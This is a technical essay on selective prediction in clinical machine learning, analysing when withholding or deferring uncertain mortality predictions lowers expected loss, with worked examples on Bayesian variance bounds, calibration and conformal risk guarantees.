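# When withholding or deferring uncertain predictions reduces expected loss

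## Prediction, loss, uncertainty and the option to withhold

Selective prediction means using a model's predictions in only some cases. The model gives each prediction an uncertainty score, and when the score is too high, the system either withholds the prediction or passes the case to someone else. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957. Selective prediction is also called "classification with a reject option" or "learning with abstention", and it matters most where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as in medicine.

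For example, Ruhe, Cinà and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Modelling in Practice*, trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, a database of 58,976 intensive care admissions, to find patients at high risk of dying during their stay. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) describes a newer system that uses the first 48 hours of a patient's records and a chest X-ray. In both cases, the input *x* is the patient's hospital data, the outcome *y* is death or survival, and the model returns a probability of death.

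### What a wrong prediction costs

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction was, given the true outcome. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. To use it, the hospital has to turn the probability into "dies" or "survives", usually with a cutoff of one half. The log loss uses the probability directly and is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the model gives a patient a 10% chance of dying. If the patient survives, the log loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. If the patient dies, it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. The log loss has no upper limit, and if the model had given a 0.1% chance of dying, the log loss for a death would have been 6.91.

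Both of these count a missed death and a false alarm equally, but hospitals do not. Rabanser gives the standard medical example, in which failing to detect a disease is often far worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. Suppose a missed death has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For the patient with a 10% chance of dying, predicting survival has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and raising the alarm has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The alarm is the better prediction, even though the patient will probably live.

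Expected loss, also called risk, is the average loss over all the patients the model might meet. The same quantity for one particular input is the conditional risk, which Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, write as

$$r(x)=\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\ell(y,h(x)),$$

where *h(x)* is the prediction, *ℓ* the loss, and *p(y | x)* the true probability of each outcome for patients with that record. The word "true" carries a lot of weight here. Suppose one in ten such patients really dies. A model that gives them 10% has a conditional risk of 0.33 under log loss. A model that gives them 1% has a conditional risk of 0.47, but anyone who worked out its expected loss from its own 1% would get 0.06. Nobody at the bedside knows *p(y | x)*, so nobody can compute *r(x)*. An uncertainty score is a stand-in for it, and a stand-in can be wrong.

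### Scores for uncertainty

The easiest score to compute is the largest class probability. If the model gives a patient a 40% chance of dying, it predicts survival with a score of 0.6. If its probabilities are correct, that prediction will be wrong for four in ten such patients.

Entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes. For two outcomes it is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is 0.33 for a 10% chance of death, 0.67 for 40%, and a maximum of 0.69 at 50%. Lechuga López and colleagues rank patients by entropy and treat those with the highest values as candidates for deferral. With two outcomes, entropy and the largest class probability rank patients by uncertainty in the same order, so the choice between them matters only with three or more classes.

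Ruhe and colleagues learned a probability distribution over network weights instead of a single set of weights. They drew several models from it, averaged their predictions, and used the variance of those predictions as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose five sampled models predict a chance of dying of 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42% for patient A, and 10, 10, 40, 70 and 70% for patient B. The average is 40% for both patients, so the entropy of that average is also the same, 0.67, but the variance is 0.0002 for A and 0.072 for B.

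Suppose all five models give a patient a 1% risk of death. All three scores mark this prediction as safe. If the patient dies, the log loss is 4.6 and the prediction is a confident error, meaning a wrong prediction that the uncertainty score marks as safe. The scores' definitions don't rule out such errors, because each score depends only on the models' outputs.

### Noise, ignorance and calibration

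The difference between A and B is usually described as one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome. The sampled models agree that about four in ten patients like A die, and more patients of the same kind would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from too little data or knowledge, and the models' disagreement over B is a sign of it. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, give a common measure of this disagreement, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. For B that is 0.67 − 0.51 = 0.16, and for A it is practically zero. The boundary between the two kinds is not firm, because measuring an additional feature can reduce the supposedly irreducible part, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. A new blood test, for example, might split patients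 like A into those who will die and those who will not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin toss, which is pure chance until someone knows the coin's full physical state. Researchers also disagree on what counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025) considers a learner with only two candidate models left, which contradict each other. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by the number of models remaining. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that the two terms are used for too many concepts, which seems right. The distinction helps a hospital decide what to do about a doubtful case, such as ordering a test or collecting more data, but it does not determine the expected loss, because a 40%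 chance of error is the same conditional risk whatever its origin.

A model is calibrated if outcomes to which it gives probability *p* happen in a fraction *p* of cases. For example, of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of death, one in ten dies. Calibration is a weak property of groups. If 12 patients in 100 die, a model that gives everybody 12% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing whose prediction to withhold. Improving calibration doesn't necessarily change that choice either. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides the model's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. With two outcomes, this moves all the probabilities towards or away from one half but leaves the patients in the same order of uncertainty. Lechuga López and colleagues measured how well several models ranked the risk of the patients they kept, averaged over withholding rates from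 0 to 99%. Temperature scaling changed the result from 0.659 to 0.657.

### Withholding, and what it costs

A system withholds when it gives no prediction on an input and incurs a specified loss instead. Coverage is the fraction of inputs on which the system keeps the model's prediction, and selective risk is the average loss over those predictions.

Suppose a hospital's model makes predictions for 100 patients and is scored with 0-1 loss. It gets 4 wrong among the 80 patients it is sure about and 6 wrong among the 20 it is unsure about. If the hospital uses all the predictions, the average loss is 10/100, or 0.10. If it withholds the 20 uncertain ones, the selective risk, which is the average loss on the remaining 80, is 4/80, or 0.05. Total expected loss also includes the burden of assessing the other 20 patients, which may involve a delay or another scan.

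| | Keep all 100 | Withhold 20, at 0.1 each | Withhold 20, at 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss from errors | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of withheld cases | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Total loss per patient | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

In the last column, selective risk has halved, but total expected loss has risen by 40%. Withholding a prediction lowers expected loss only if the penalty for withholding is less than the conditional risk. The break-even penalty is therefore 0.3 per withheld patient, the model's error rate on the 20 doubtful cases.

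Selective risk does not measure any of this. Franc and colleagues observe that predictions in the rejected region do not count towards it and can therefore be arbitrary. The model could get all 20 doubtful patients wrong and the selective risk would still be 0.05. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "generalized risk" that divides the total loss on kept predictions by the number of all cases, here 4/100 = 0.04. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient receives a wrong prediction that the system did not withhold. Generalized risk is better for comparing systems over many thresholds, but it also adds no loss for a withheld case, so it cannot increase as the system withholds more.

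One reason people report selective risk anyway is that the loss from withholding a prediction is hard to specify. Franc and colleagues mention applications in which errors and rejections are measured in different physical units. A hospital has this problem when it weighs deaths against hours of a specialist's time. It can avoid stating how many hours equal one death by setting a target for selective risk and keeping as many predictions as the target allows, or by fixing the coverage and minimizing selective risk. Either choice still implicitly assigns a loss to withholding a patient's prediction.

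Unlike withholding, deferral passes the input to a person or another model, whose errors also count toward the total loss. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) write this total as the model's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the rest. The human's loss may include a penalty for asking, even when the answer is correct. If a doctor takes the 20 doubtful patients and gets 3 wrong, the total falls from 10 errors to 7. If the doctor gets 7 wrong, the total rises to 11. The selective risk is 0.05 in both cases.

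A notice that the model has withheld its prediction evidently affects the doctor who reads it, so doctors' unaided performance may be a poor basis for estimating the doctor's share. For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians treat written cases of acute respiratory failure. On decisions where the model's prediction was likely to do harm, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 31% of the time without any AI and 42% of the time when a message said the model was deferring to them, a statistically significant increase. Overall accuracy on these decisions was also lower with the message (55% against 62%), but that difference was not statistically significant.

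### Three meanings of "bound"

Papers on uncertainty often announce a bound on the loss, and the word covers three different promises.

Ruhe and colleagues derive a floor and a ceiling on the log loss of a single patient's prediction from the variance across the sampled models. For patient B, with a variance of 0.072, the loss must lie between 0.08 and 2.55, whether B lives or dies. These bounds follow from arithmetic alone and need no assumptions about the data. But the ceiling rises as the variance shrinks, and there is no ceiling when the sampled models agree exactly, so the limit on the loss of uncertain predictions does not carry over to confident ones.

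Another kind of guarantee limits the average loss. Conformal risk control uses held-out cases (the calibration data) to set a threshold that keeps the expected loss at or below a level the user picks, say 0.05. The original method needs a loss that never rises as its control parameter increases, but *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relaxes this restriction for sufficiently stable algorithms. Simeone and Romano stress that the expectation is taken over the calibration data as well as the new case. For example, if many hospitals each set a threshold using their own past patients, and half end up with an average loss of 0.02 and half with 0.08, the guarantee holds even though half the hospitals exceed the 0.05 they asked for.

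The third promise is a limit on average loss that holds with high probability over the data used to check it. Simeone and Romano write it as

$$\mathbb{P}\{\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\le\beta\}\ge 1-\delta,$$

with the inner average over new cases and the outer probability over the calibration data. With *β* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.1, no more than about one hospital in ten should end up above 0.05. *Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (2025) aims for this kind of limit when picking out low-risk cancer patients, and *Learn then Test* (2021) applies it to selective risk, using an exact binomial calculation on the calibration cases that pass the threshold. The stronger promise has a price. Suppose a hospital fixes its threshold in advance and finds 4 errors among 80 kept patients. The observed rate is 5%, but at 90% confidence the binomial calculation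 supports a limit of only about 9.7%.

A high-probability limit on risk is still a limit on an average over patients. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) compares methods for software that confirms from video that a surgeon has reached a safety checkpoint in gallbladder removal. One method certifies the overall risk with high probability but gives no guarantee for any particular group of cases. Another protects every group, but only in expectation over the calibration data.

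The conformal guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the held-out data and future inputs could be reordered without changing their joint distribution. If a hospital checks its model on last year's patients and then opens a burns unit, this assumption no longer holds. Distribution shift is the general term for such a difference between the data used to build and check a model and the data it is later applied to.

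## What the spread of a model's predictions implies about its log loss

Ruhe and colleagues derive a lower and an upper bound on the log loss of a single prediction from a limit on how widely their model's sampled predictions can spread. The model is a Bayesian neural network, meaning it has a probability distribution over its weights. Its sampled predictions for a patient have average *m* and variance *v*. Since each prediction lies between 0 and 1, *m* limits how large *v* can be. If *m* is 1%, for example, very few of the predictions can be large.

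### From variance to log loss

The exact limit is the Bhatia–Davis inequality. For numbers between 0 and 1 it is

$$v\le m(1-m).$$

A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so the average of the squared predictions is at most *m*. The variance is that average minus *m*², so it is at most *m* − *m*². The variance equals this bound only if every sampled prediction is exactly 0 or 1.

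*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses an identity that also shows what fills the gap between the two sides. If *p* is a single sampled prediction and E the average over the samples, then

$$m(1-m)=\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]+v.$$

The first term on the right is the noise that the sampled models predict (the aleatoric part), and the second is their disagreement. Patients A and B from the previous section both had an average prediction of 40%, so *m*(1 − *m*) is 0.24 for each. For B, whose sampled predictions ranged from 10% to 70%, the 0.24 splits into 0.168 of noise and 0.072 of disagreement. For A, almost all of it is noise.

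The next step is to solve the inequality for *m*. Rearranged, it becomes *m*² − *m* + *v* ≤ 0, which holds only between the two roots of the quadratic:

$$\tfrac12-\tfrac12\sqrt{1-4v}\;\le\; m\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-4v}.$$

The log loss is −ln *m* if the patient dies and −ln(1 − *m*) if the patient survives. Since the interval is symmetric around one half, 1 − *m* lies in it whenever *m* does, and one pair of limits covers both outcomes:

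$$-\ln\!\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1-4v}\right)\le \text{log loss}\le -\ln\!\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\sqrt{1-4v}\right).$$

| Variance *v* | Range allowed for *m* | Lowest possible log loss | Highest possible log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 only | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.10 | 0.113 to 0.887 | 0.12 | 2.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 to 0.990 | 0.01 | 4.60 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | no limit |

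A variance of 0.25 is the largest possible. It requires half the sampled models to predict certain death and the other half certain survival, so the average is 50% and the loss is ln 2 whatever happens. At the other end of the table, the ceiling rises by about 2.3 for every tenfold fall in variance. (The floor and the ceiling always add up to −ln *v*, and for small variances the floor is negligible.)

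The limits are often loose. For patient B they are 0.08 and 2.55, but the average of 40% gives a loss of 0.92 if B dies and 0.51 if B survives. Anyone who can compute *v* also has *m*, which gives the two possible losses exactly, so the bound adds nothing to what a hospital knows about an individual patient. It is useful only for reasoning about what happens when a system sorts patients by variance alone.

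### Which predictions the ceiling covers

Suppose a hospital withholds every prediction whose variance across the sampled models is above 0.01. The withheld predictions could have had a log loss of at most 4.60, but no such limit applies to the kept predictions as a group. Lowering the threshold doesn't create one, because a prediction for which the sampled models all give exactly the same probability passes any threshold, however high its log loss.

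The bound is still useful to a hospital that uses every prediction. When the sampled models disagree, averaging them pulls the prediction towards the middle and rules out an extreme loss on that patient. The hospital would lose this benefit of averaging if it withheld the prediction.

The floor is a better argument for withholding because it guarantees a minimum loss for an uncertain prediction. If withholding incurs a loss of 0.3 on the log-loss scale, it is certain to reduce loss whenever the floor is above 0.3. This requires a variance above 0.192, which is close to the maximum of 0.25. For smaller variances, the floor doesn't determine whether withholding helps.

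Both limits also apply only to log loss. With a variance of 0.10, the average can be anywhere from 11% to 89%, so the hospital might predict either death or survival, and either prediction might be wrong. The bound therefore places no useful limit on 0-1 loss, or on a loss that counts a missed death ten times as heavily as a false alarm.

The bound depends only on the model's outputs, so it would hold even for a model that was wrong about everything. Suppose we replace every sampled prediction *p* from a trained network with 1 − *p*, so that 2% becomes 98%. The variances stay the same, and every row of the table still holds, but if the original network was good, nearly all of the confident predictions are now wrong. Inferring low loss from low variance requires a further premise that connects *m* to the outcomes, and calibration is the obvious candidate.

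Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, apply the same inequality in the other direction. If the average is close to 0 or 1, the variance must be small, however much the sampled models disagree in their raw scores. Consider a patient whose five sampled predictions are 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 3%. The largest is 300 times the smallest, and a doctor would probably treat a 3% risk of death differently from a 0.01% risk. Yet the variance is 0.00013, lower than the 0.0002 for patient A, whose predictions all lay between 38% and 42%. A low variance can therefore result from an extreme average, in which case it is not independent evidence that the average is right.

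Toure and Stephens found that this matters when the dangerous outcome is rare. They trained a Bayesian network to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and compared scores for choosing which images to defer. They measured the miss rate, which is the share of serious cases among the kept images that the model graded as safe. With 80% of the images kept, deferring by the summed variance of the serious grades gave a miss rate of 0.409, about the same as ordinary entropy (0.401). The most severe grade had an average probability of only about 0.06, so its variance could add little to the sum. Dividing each serious grade's variance by its average probability, and deferring by the larger of the two results, lowered the miss rate to 0.302. This corrected score also beat the summed variance when they sampled predictions in two other ways, although it was not always the best score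 overall.

### Patients unlike the training data

Ruhe and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their bound. A conventional network can make a very confident prediction for a patient far from its training data and incur a large loss, which they write is "not possible" for a Bayesian network. The inequality doesn't support this, because it rules out a large loss when the variance is high but doesn't show that the variance is high for unfamiliar patients. That depends on whether the sampled neural networks disagree about those patients, which an inequality about averages can't establish.

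Bayes' rule defines an ideal distribution over a network's weights given the training data, called the posterior, but nobody can compute it exactly for a network of realistic size. Ruhe and colleagues use an approximation, and they accept that if it is poor, the network can make wrong predictions with low variance. They also mention mislabelled records as a possible cause of confident errors. These admissions are hard to reconcile with the phrase "not possible", and Ruhe and colleagues give them as the reason for testing the idea on data.

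The caveat about approximation is also too narrow, because the problem can remain even when the posterior is exact. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) give a simple example in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, which make different predictions everywhere, and the data come from the first over a limited range of inputs. After enough data, a perfect Bayesian is sure of the first hypothesis, so the uncertainty disappears for all possible inputs, including those outside that range, where neither hypothesis need hold. They also study infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. With common designs, the uncertainty in these networks did not follow the distribution of the training inputs either.

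Ruhe and colleagues used networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that if one feature of a patient's record grows without limit, then under mild conditions the variance of such a network's predictions levels off. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions and is linear within each. As the feature grows, the input eventually stays in one region, where the raw score grows towards plus or minus infinity, so the predicted probability approaches 0 or 1.

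For a mortality model, each sampled network then ends up predicting certain death or certain survival, which is exactly when *v* equals *m*(1 − *m*). If one sampled network in ten predicts death and the others survival, the average is 10%, the variance is 0.09 and the log loss is at most 2.30. If they all predict survival, the variance is zero and a death has an infinite log loss. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) gives some reason to expect the samples to split, since it shows that a Gaussian distribution over the weights reduces overconfidence far from the data in two-class problems. This is compatible with Ulmer and Cinà's result, because the fixed level where the variance settles need not be low. But the Gaussian distribution does not rule out overconfidence.

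### The test on intensive care patients

Ruhe and colleagues excluded the 7,821 newborns in MIMIC-III, trained on 36,944 of the remaining patients and kept 9,237 intensive care stays for testing. They used 25 clinical features, such as age, blood pressure and potassium. They trained the network with Bayes by Backprop, which learns a mean and a spread for each weight. They sorted the test patients by variance and added up the log loss.

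The most uncertain fifth of the patients contributed about 20 times as much loss as the most certain fifth. Within the most certain fifth, the network's AUROC was close to 1. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor.

This is good evidence that variance was a useful score for these patients, but not evidence for the bound, which would have held even if the most certain fifth had contributed the most loss. A ratio of 20 can also arise without Bayesian methods or sampled models, because some patients' outcomes are easier to predict than others'. If a model correctly predicts a 0.5% risk of death for one group of patients and a 30% risk for another, its average log loss is 0.031 in the first group and 0.611 in the second, again a ratio of about 20.

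Ruhe and colleagues also compared their Bayesian network with a conventional one, using the conventional network's own probabilities as its score. The Bayesian score separated correct predictions from errors with an AUROC of 0.837, against 0.797 for the conventional network. The conventional network did better on a second measure, the share of flagged predictions that were wrong, averaged as the threshold loosened to catch more of the errors. Its figure was 0.377, against 0.326 for the Bayesian network. Each score had to find its own model's errors, so these figures also depend on how many errors each model made. They don't establish that sampling many models found errors better than a single model's probabilities did.

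Sampling had a clearer advantage on the patients left out of training. Ruhe and colleagues gave the network the newborns' records after replacing features that would obviously identify them, such as age and weight, with averages from the training data. The network's average uncertainty was about 230% higher than on ordinary patients. For an ethnic minority also held out of training, it was 130% higher. The Bayesian score distinguished out-of-domain patients from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.759, while the conventional network's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than chance.

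How much a 230% rise in variance protects the newborns from confident errors depends on the starting variance. Toure and Stephens repeated the adult-to-newborn test with a different Bayesian network and 44 features, and found a smaller rise. The average variance of the predicted chance of death rose by a factor of 1.71, from about 0.014 for adults to 0.024 for newborns. At those values, the ceiling on log loss falls only from 4.2 to 3.7, so the network could still give a probability of 2.5% to what actually happened to a newborn. Many newborns also had a variance well below the average, and hence a higher ceiling. Toure and Stephens note that the scores of both groups cluster near zero, and the AUROC for telling them apart by variance was 0.778.

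The result for the ethnic minority looks weaker. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained a range of models on MIMIC-III and on eICU, a database from many American hospitals, each time leaving out one group of patients defined by ethnicity, sex, diagnosis or type of admission. The uncertainty scores reliably separated only the newborns from ordinary patients. Predictions for newborns did need a warning, since the models' AUROC for predicting their deaths ranged from 0.34 to 0.52, mostly worse than guessing. However, the study used 588 features instead of the earlier experiment's 25, and with that many, Bayes by Backprop predicted mortality poorly even for ordinary patients (an AUROC of 0.628 on MIMIC-III, against 0.847 for a conventional network). The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an average can rise by 130% while most of the individual scores overlap,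 but a hospital deciding whether to withhold one patient's prediction has only that patient's score.

### Why the scores also sorted another model's errors

The experiment's most puzzling result concerns a model that the bound does not cover. Ruhe and colleagues trained a gradient boosting model on the same data, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. They then sorted the test patients by the *neural network's* variance and added up the *trees'* log loss. Again, the loss was concentrated in the patients for whom the network's variance was high. The trees also had a lower total loss than the network.

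The bound can't explain this, because it applies to the average of the network's sampled predictions, and the trees make a separate prediction. If the network's variance for a patient is 0.25, its log loss must be 0.693, but the trees might have predicted a 0.01% chance of death and incurred a loss of 9.21 if the patient died. Ruhe and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mathematical explanation for the transfer.

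A likely explanation is that some patients are hard to predict for every model. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) divides the conditional risk of a prediction into the loss that even the best possible predictor would incur on that input and the excess over it, called regret. The first part is the same for the network and the trees. If 30% of patients with the same recorded features die, no model that uses only those features can get its average log loss on them below 0.611. Any score that picks out these patients will therefore pick out predictions with high average loss from both models.

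For a Bayesian model, variance estimates regret, measured by squared error, as Paplhám and colleagues explain. To reduce the risk of the predictions it keeps, a system should instead withhold those with the highest total conditional risk, which can be different predictions from those with the highest variance. Patient A has a variance of 0.0002 and an average of 40%. Another patient, with four predictions of 1% and one of 30%, has a variance of 0.013 and an average of 6.8%. If the averages are right, a prediction of survival is wrong for 40% of patients like A and 6.8% of patients like the other. Withholding the prediction with the higher variance would therefore keep the riskier one, Patient A's.

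The inequality itself is probably part of the reason this didn't spoil the results on MIMIC-III. The variance can be large only if the average prediction is well away from 0 and 1. When the average predictions are roughly right, patients with such averages have outcomes that are uncertain for any model, so variance can pick out noisy cases even though it doesn't measure noise. The two models may also have had similar regret, since they learned from the same records and a combination of symptoms that was rare in those records would have been unfamiliar to both.

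*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) similarly used one language model's probabilities to decide which of another's answers to trust. This worked better than asking GPT-4 how confident it was, since GPT-4 gave 0.9 for half of the questions. The suggested explanation for the method's success is that different models do poorly on related concepts. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) has a second model read the first one's answer and treats a low probability for the answer's words as a sign of error. This score can expose a confident error because it depends on the answer itself. In the MIMIC-III experiment, the network's variance did not depend on the trees' predictions, so it could not reveal a confident error in the trees' prediction for a patient on whom the sampled networks agreed.

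If the benefit comes mainly from finding hard patients, a single conventional network should provide much of it. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty estimation for classification and risk prediction on medical tabular data*, tested this on 21,139 stays from MIMIC-III, comparing the entropy of one network's prediction with the entropy of the average prediction from five. Only 13% of patients died, and the patients with the most certain predictions were mostly survivors. As the researchers excluded more of the uncertain patients, the AUROC got worse. A low average loss in the remaining group may show little more than that few of its members died.

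When the researchers gave deaths more weight in training, excluding uncertain patients did improve the AUROC. The average over five networks then scored better than a single network, but only slightly when 20% of the patients were excluded, which the researchers thought was about the most a hospital would accept. A single network has no sampled predictions and therefore no variance, so the bound doesn't explain its success, which depends on whether its probabilities match how often patients die.

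## When a model's stated probabilities predict its own loss

A stated probability implies an expected loss. If a model gives a patient a 90% chance of survival, its log loss will be 0.105 if the patient survives and 2.303 if the patient dies. If that probability is correct, the expected loss is 0.325. This is the entropy of the prediction, so entropy is the model's estimate of its own conditional risk. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that measures of uncertainty should generally be derived in this way from the loss of an actual decision. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes the result as a subjective expected loss, which is separate from the loss the model incurs.

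### From stated probability to actual loss

A self-estimate of this kind requires a proper loss, meaning one whose average is lowest when a forecaster reports the true probability. Log loss and squared loss are both proper. Squared loss is (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. The absolute difference between *y* and *p* is not proper, because if the true chance of survival is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average difference of 0.42, while exaggerating to 100% gives 0.30.

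Let *p* be the stated chance of survival and *q* the true one. The actual expected loss is *qℓ*(1, *p*) + (1 − *q*)*ℓ*(0, *p*). The self-estimate, *H(p)*, is the same expression with *p* in place of *q*, so the two differ by (*q* − *p*)[*ℓ*(1, *p*) − *ℓ*(0, *p*)]. For a smooth proper loss, the bracket is the slope of *H* at *p*. (Changing *p* alters *H* through the outcome's probability and through the report, but a small change in the report has no effect at the minimum.) Therefore

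$$\text{expected loss}=H(p)+(q-p)\,H'(p).$$

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, build a theory of loss prediction on this formula. For log loss, *H'(p)* is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). If the model states 0.9 and the true probability is 0.7, *H'*(0.9) is −2.197 and the expected loss is 0.3251 + 0.4394 = 0.7645, more than twice the 0.3251 implied by the model's stated probability. As the previous section noted, no model can average below 0.611 on such patients, so a better model could avoid only 0.154 of this loss.

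| Stated chance | True chance | Self-estimate of log loss | Actual expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.056 | 0.975 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.765 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.611 | 0.780 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.611 | 0.441 |

The stated chance is wrong by 20 percentage points in every row, but the resulting error in the self-estimate depends on how confident the prediction was. At a stated chance of 0.99, the actual loss is 17 times the self-estimate, and at 0.5 the two are equal. In the last row the model was underconfident, so its actual loss was lower than its self-estimate.

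Nobody knows *q* for an individual patient, but if the model is calibrated, the average *q* among all patients with the same stated *p* equals *p*, so the model's estimate of its own loss is right on average. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) illustrates this with an umbrella. Suppose carrying it on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without it in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9, so that it is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. On days with a 60% forecast, carrying it has an expected loss of 0.04, and if the forecasts are calibrated, the actual loss on those days will average 0.04. A second calibrated forecaster might have said 30% on one of the same days without contradicting the first, because each probability is an average over a different set of days.

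### How often a calibrated model can be badly wrong

Calibration also limits how often large losses occur. The log loss reaches *t* when the model gave a probability of e^(−*t*) or less to what happened. If *t* is above ln 2, this probability is below one half, so at most one of the two outcomes can have it. Among patients with the same prediction, calibration means that this unlikely outcome happens exactly as often as the model stated, which is at most e^(−*t*) of the time. Averaging over all predictions gives

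$$\mathbb{P}(\text{log loss}\ge t)\le e^{-t}\qquad\text{for } t>\ln 2.$$

A calibrated model therefore has a log loss of 4.61 or more on at most 1% of patients, and of 6.91 or more on at most 0.1%. The bound cannot be improved in general, since a model that gives every patient a 1% risk of death, when exactly 1% die, has a loss of 4.61 on those who die.

Unlike the variance ceiling in the previous section, this bound covers confident predictions. However, it limits only how often large losses occur, not how large they are. A perfectly calibrated model used on 100,000 patients could still have a loss of 6.91 or more on 100 of them.

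A small calibration error also weakens the bound considerably. Gopalan and Hu define the expected calibration error as the average absolute difference between the stated probability and the actual frequency. With an error of *ε*, the bound becomes e^(−*t*) + *ε*. An error of one percentage point therefore raises the bound for a loss of 6.91 from 0.1% to 1.1%. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 0.1% risk of death and 1.1% of them die. Its self-estimate of log loss is 0.008, but its actual log loss is 0.077.

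With *K* possible outcomes and *t* above ln *K*, at most *K* − 1 outcomes can have a probability of e^(−*t*) or less, so the bound becomes (*K* − 1)e^(−*t*). For ten possible diagnoses, the chance of a loss of 6.91 or more is at most 0.9%. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) distinguishes several forms of calibration, and this version of the bound needs the class-wise form. It requires that, for each diagnosis separately, a fraction *v* of the patients to whom the model gives that diagnosis probability *v* have it. The chance that a patient has a particular diagnosis to which the model gave e^(−*t*) or less is then the average of those small probabilities, and adding these chances over the diagnoses gives the bound.

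The most common form of calibration in practice, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), is confidence calibration, which checks only the outcome the model gives the highest probability. This check is too weak for the bound to hold. Suppose a model always gives three diagnoses probabilities of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and their true frequencies are 90%, 0% and 10%. The model is confidence-calibrated, but it has a loss of 6.91 on one patient in ten, when the bound would allow one in 500. In an example from Resin and colleagues, a model gives three outcomes probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% when their true probabilities are 40%, 50% and 10%. It also passes the check, although it is wrong about which outcome is most likely.

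Even class-wise calibration does not make entropy a reliable guide to which predictions to withhold. Suppose there are four diagnoses and two equally large groups of patients:

| | Stated probabilities | True frequencies | Entropy | Actual log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40, 10, 40, 10% | 30, 20, 40, 10% | 1.19 | 1.33 |
| Group 2 | 40, 10, 25, 25% | 50, 0, 25, 25% | 1.29 | 1.15 |

The model is class-wise calibrated because its errors on the first two diagnoses cancel between the groups. Its average entropy equals its average loss. But a hospital that withheld the half of the predictions with higher entropy would withhold the group with lower loss. Ruling this out requires auto-calibration, meaning that the outcomes match the whole list of stated probabilities at once. Resin and colleagues note that auto-calibration is very hard to check with more than two outcomes. With two outcomes,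 it is the same as class-wise calibration.

### Why calibration on average is too weak

Errors can still cancel when there are only two outcomes. Suppose a model gives every patient a 95% chance of survival, but half the patients have a true survival rate of 99% and the other half 91%. The average is 95%, so the model is perfectly calibrated, and its self-estimate of log loss is 0.199 for every patient. The actual loss is 0.081 in the first group and 0.316 in the second. If withholding a prediction carries a loss of 0.25, the hospital would keep every prediction based on the self-estimate, but it would do better to withhold predictions for the whole second group. The tail bound also fails in that group, because each death gives a loss of 3.00 and the bound allows a loss that large for at most 5% of patients, while 9% of the group die.

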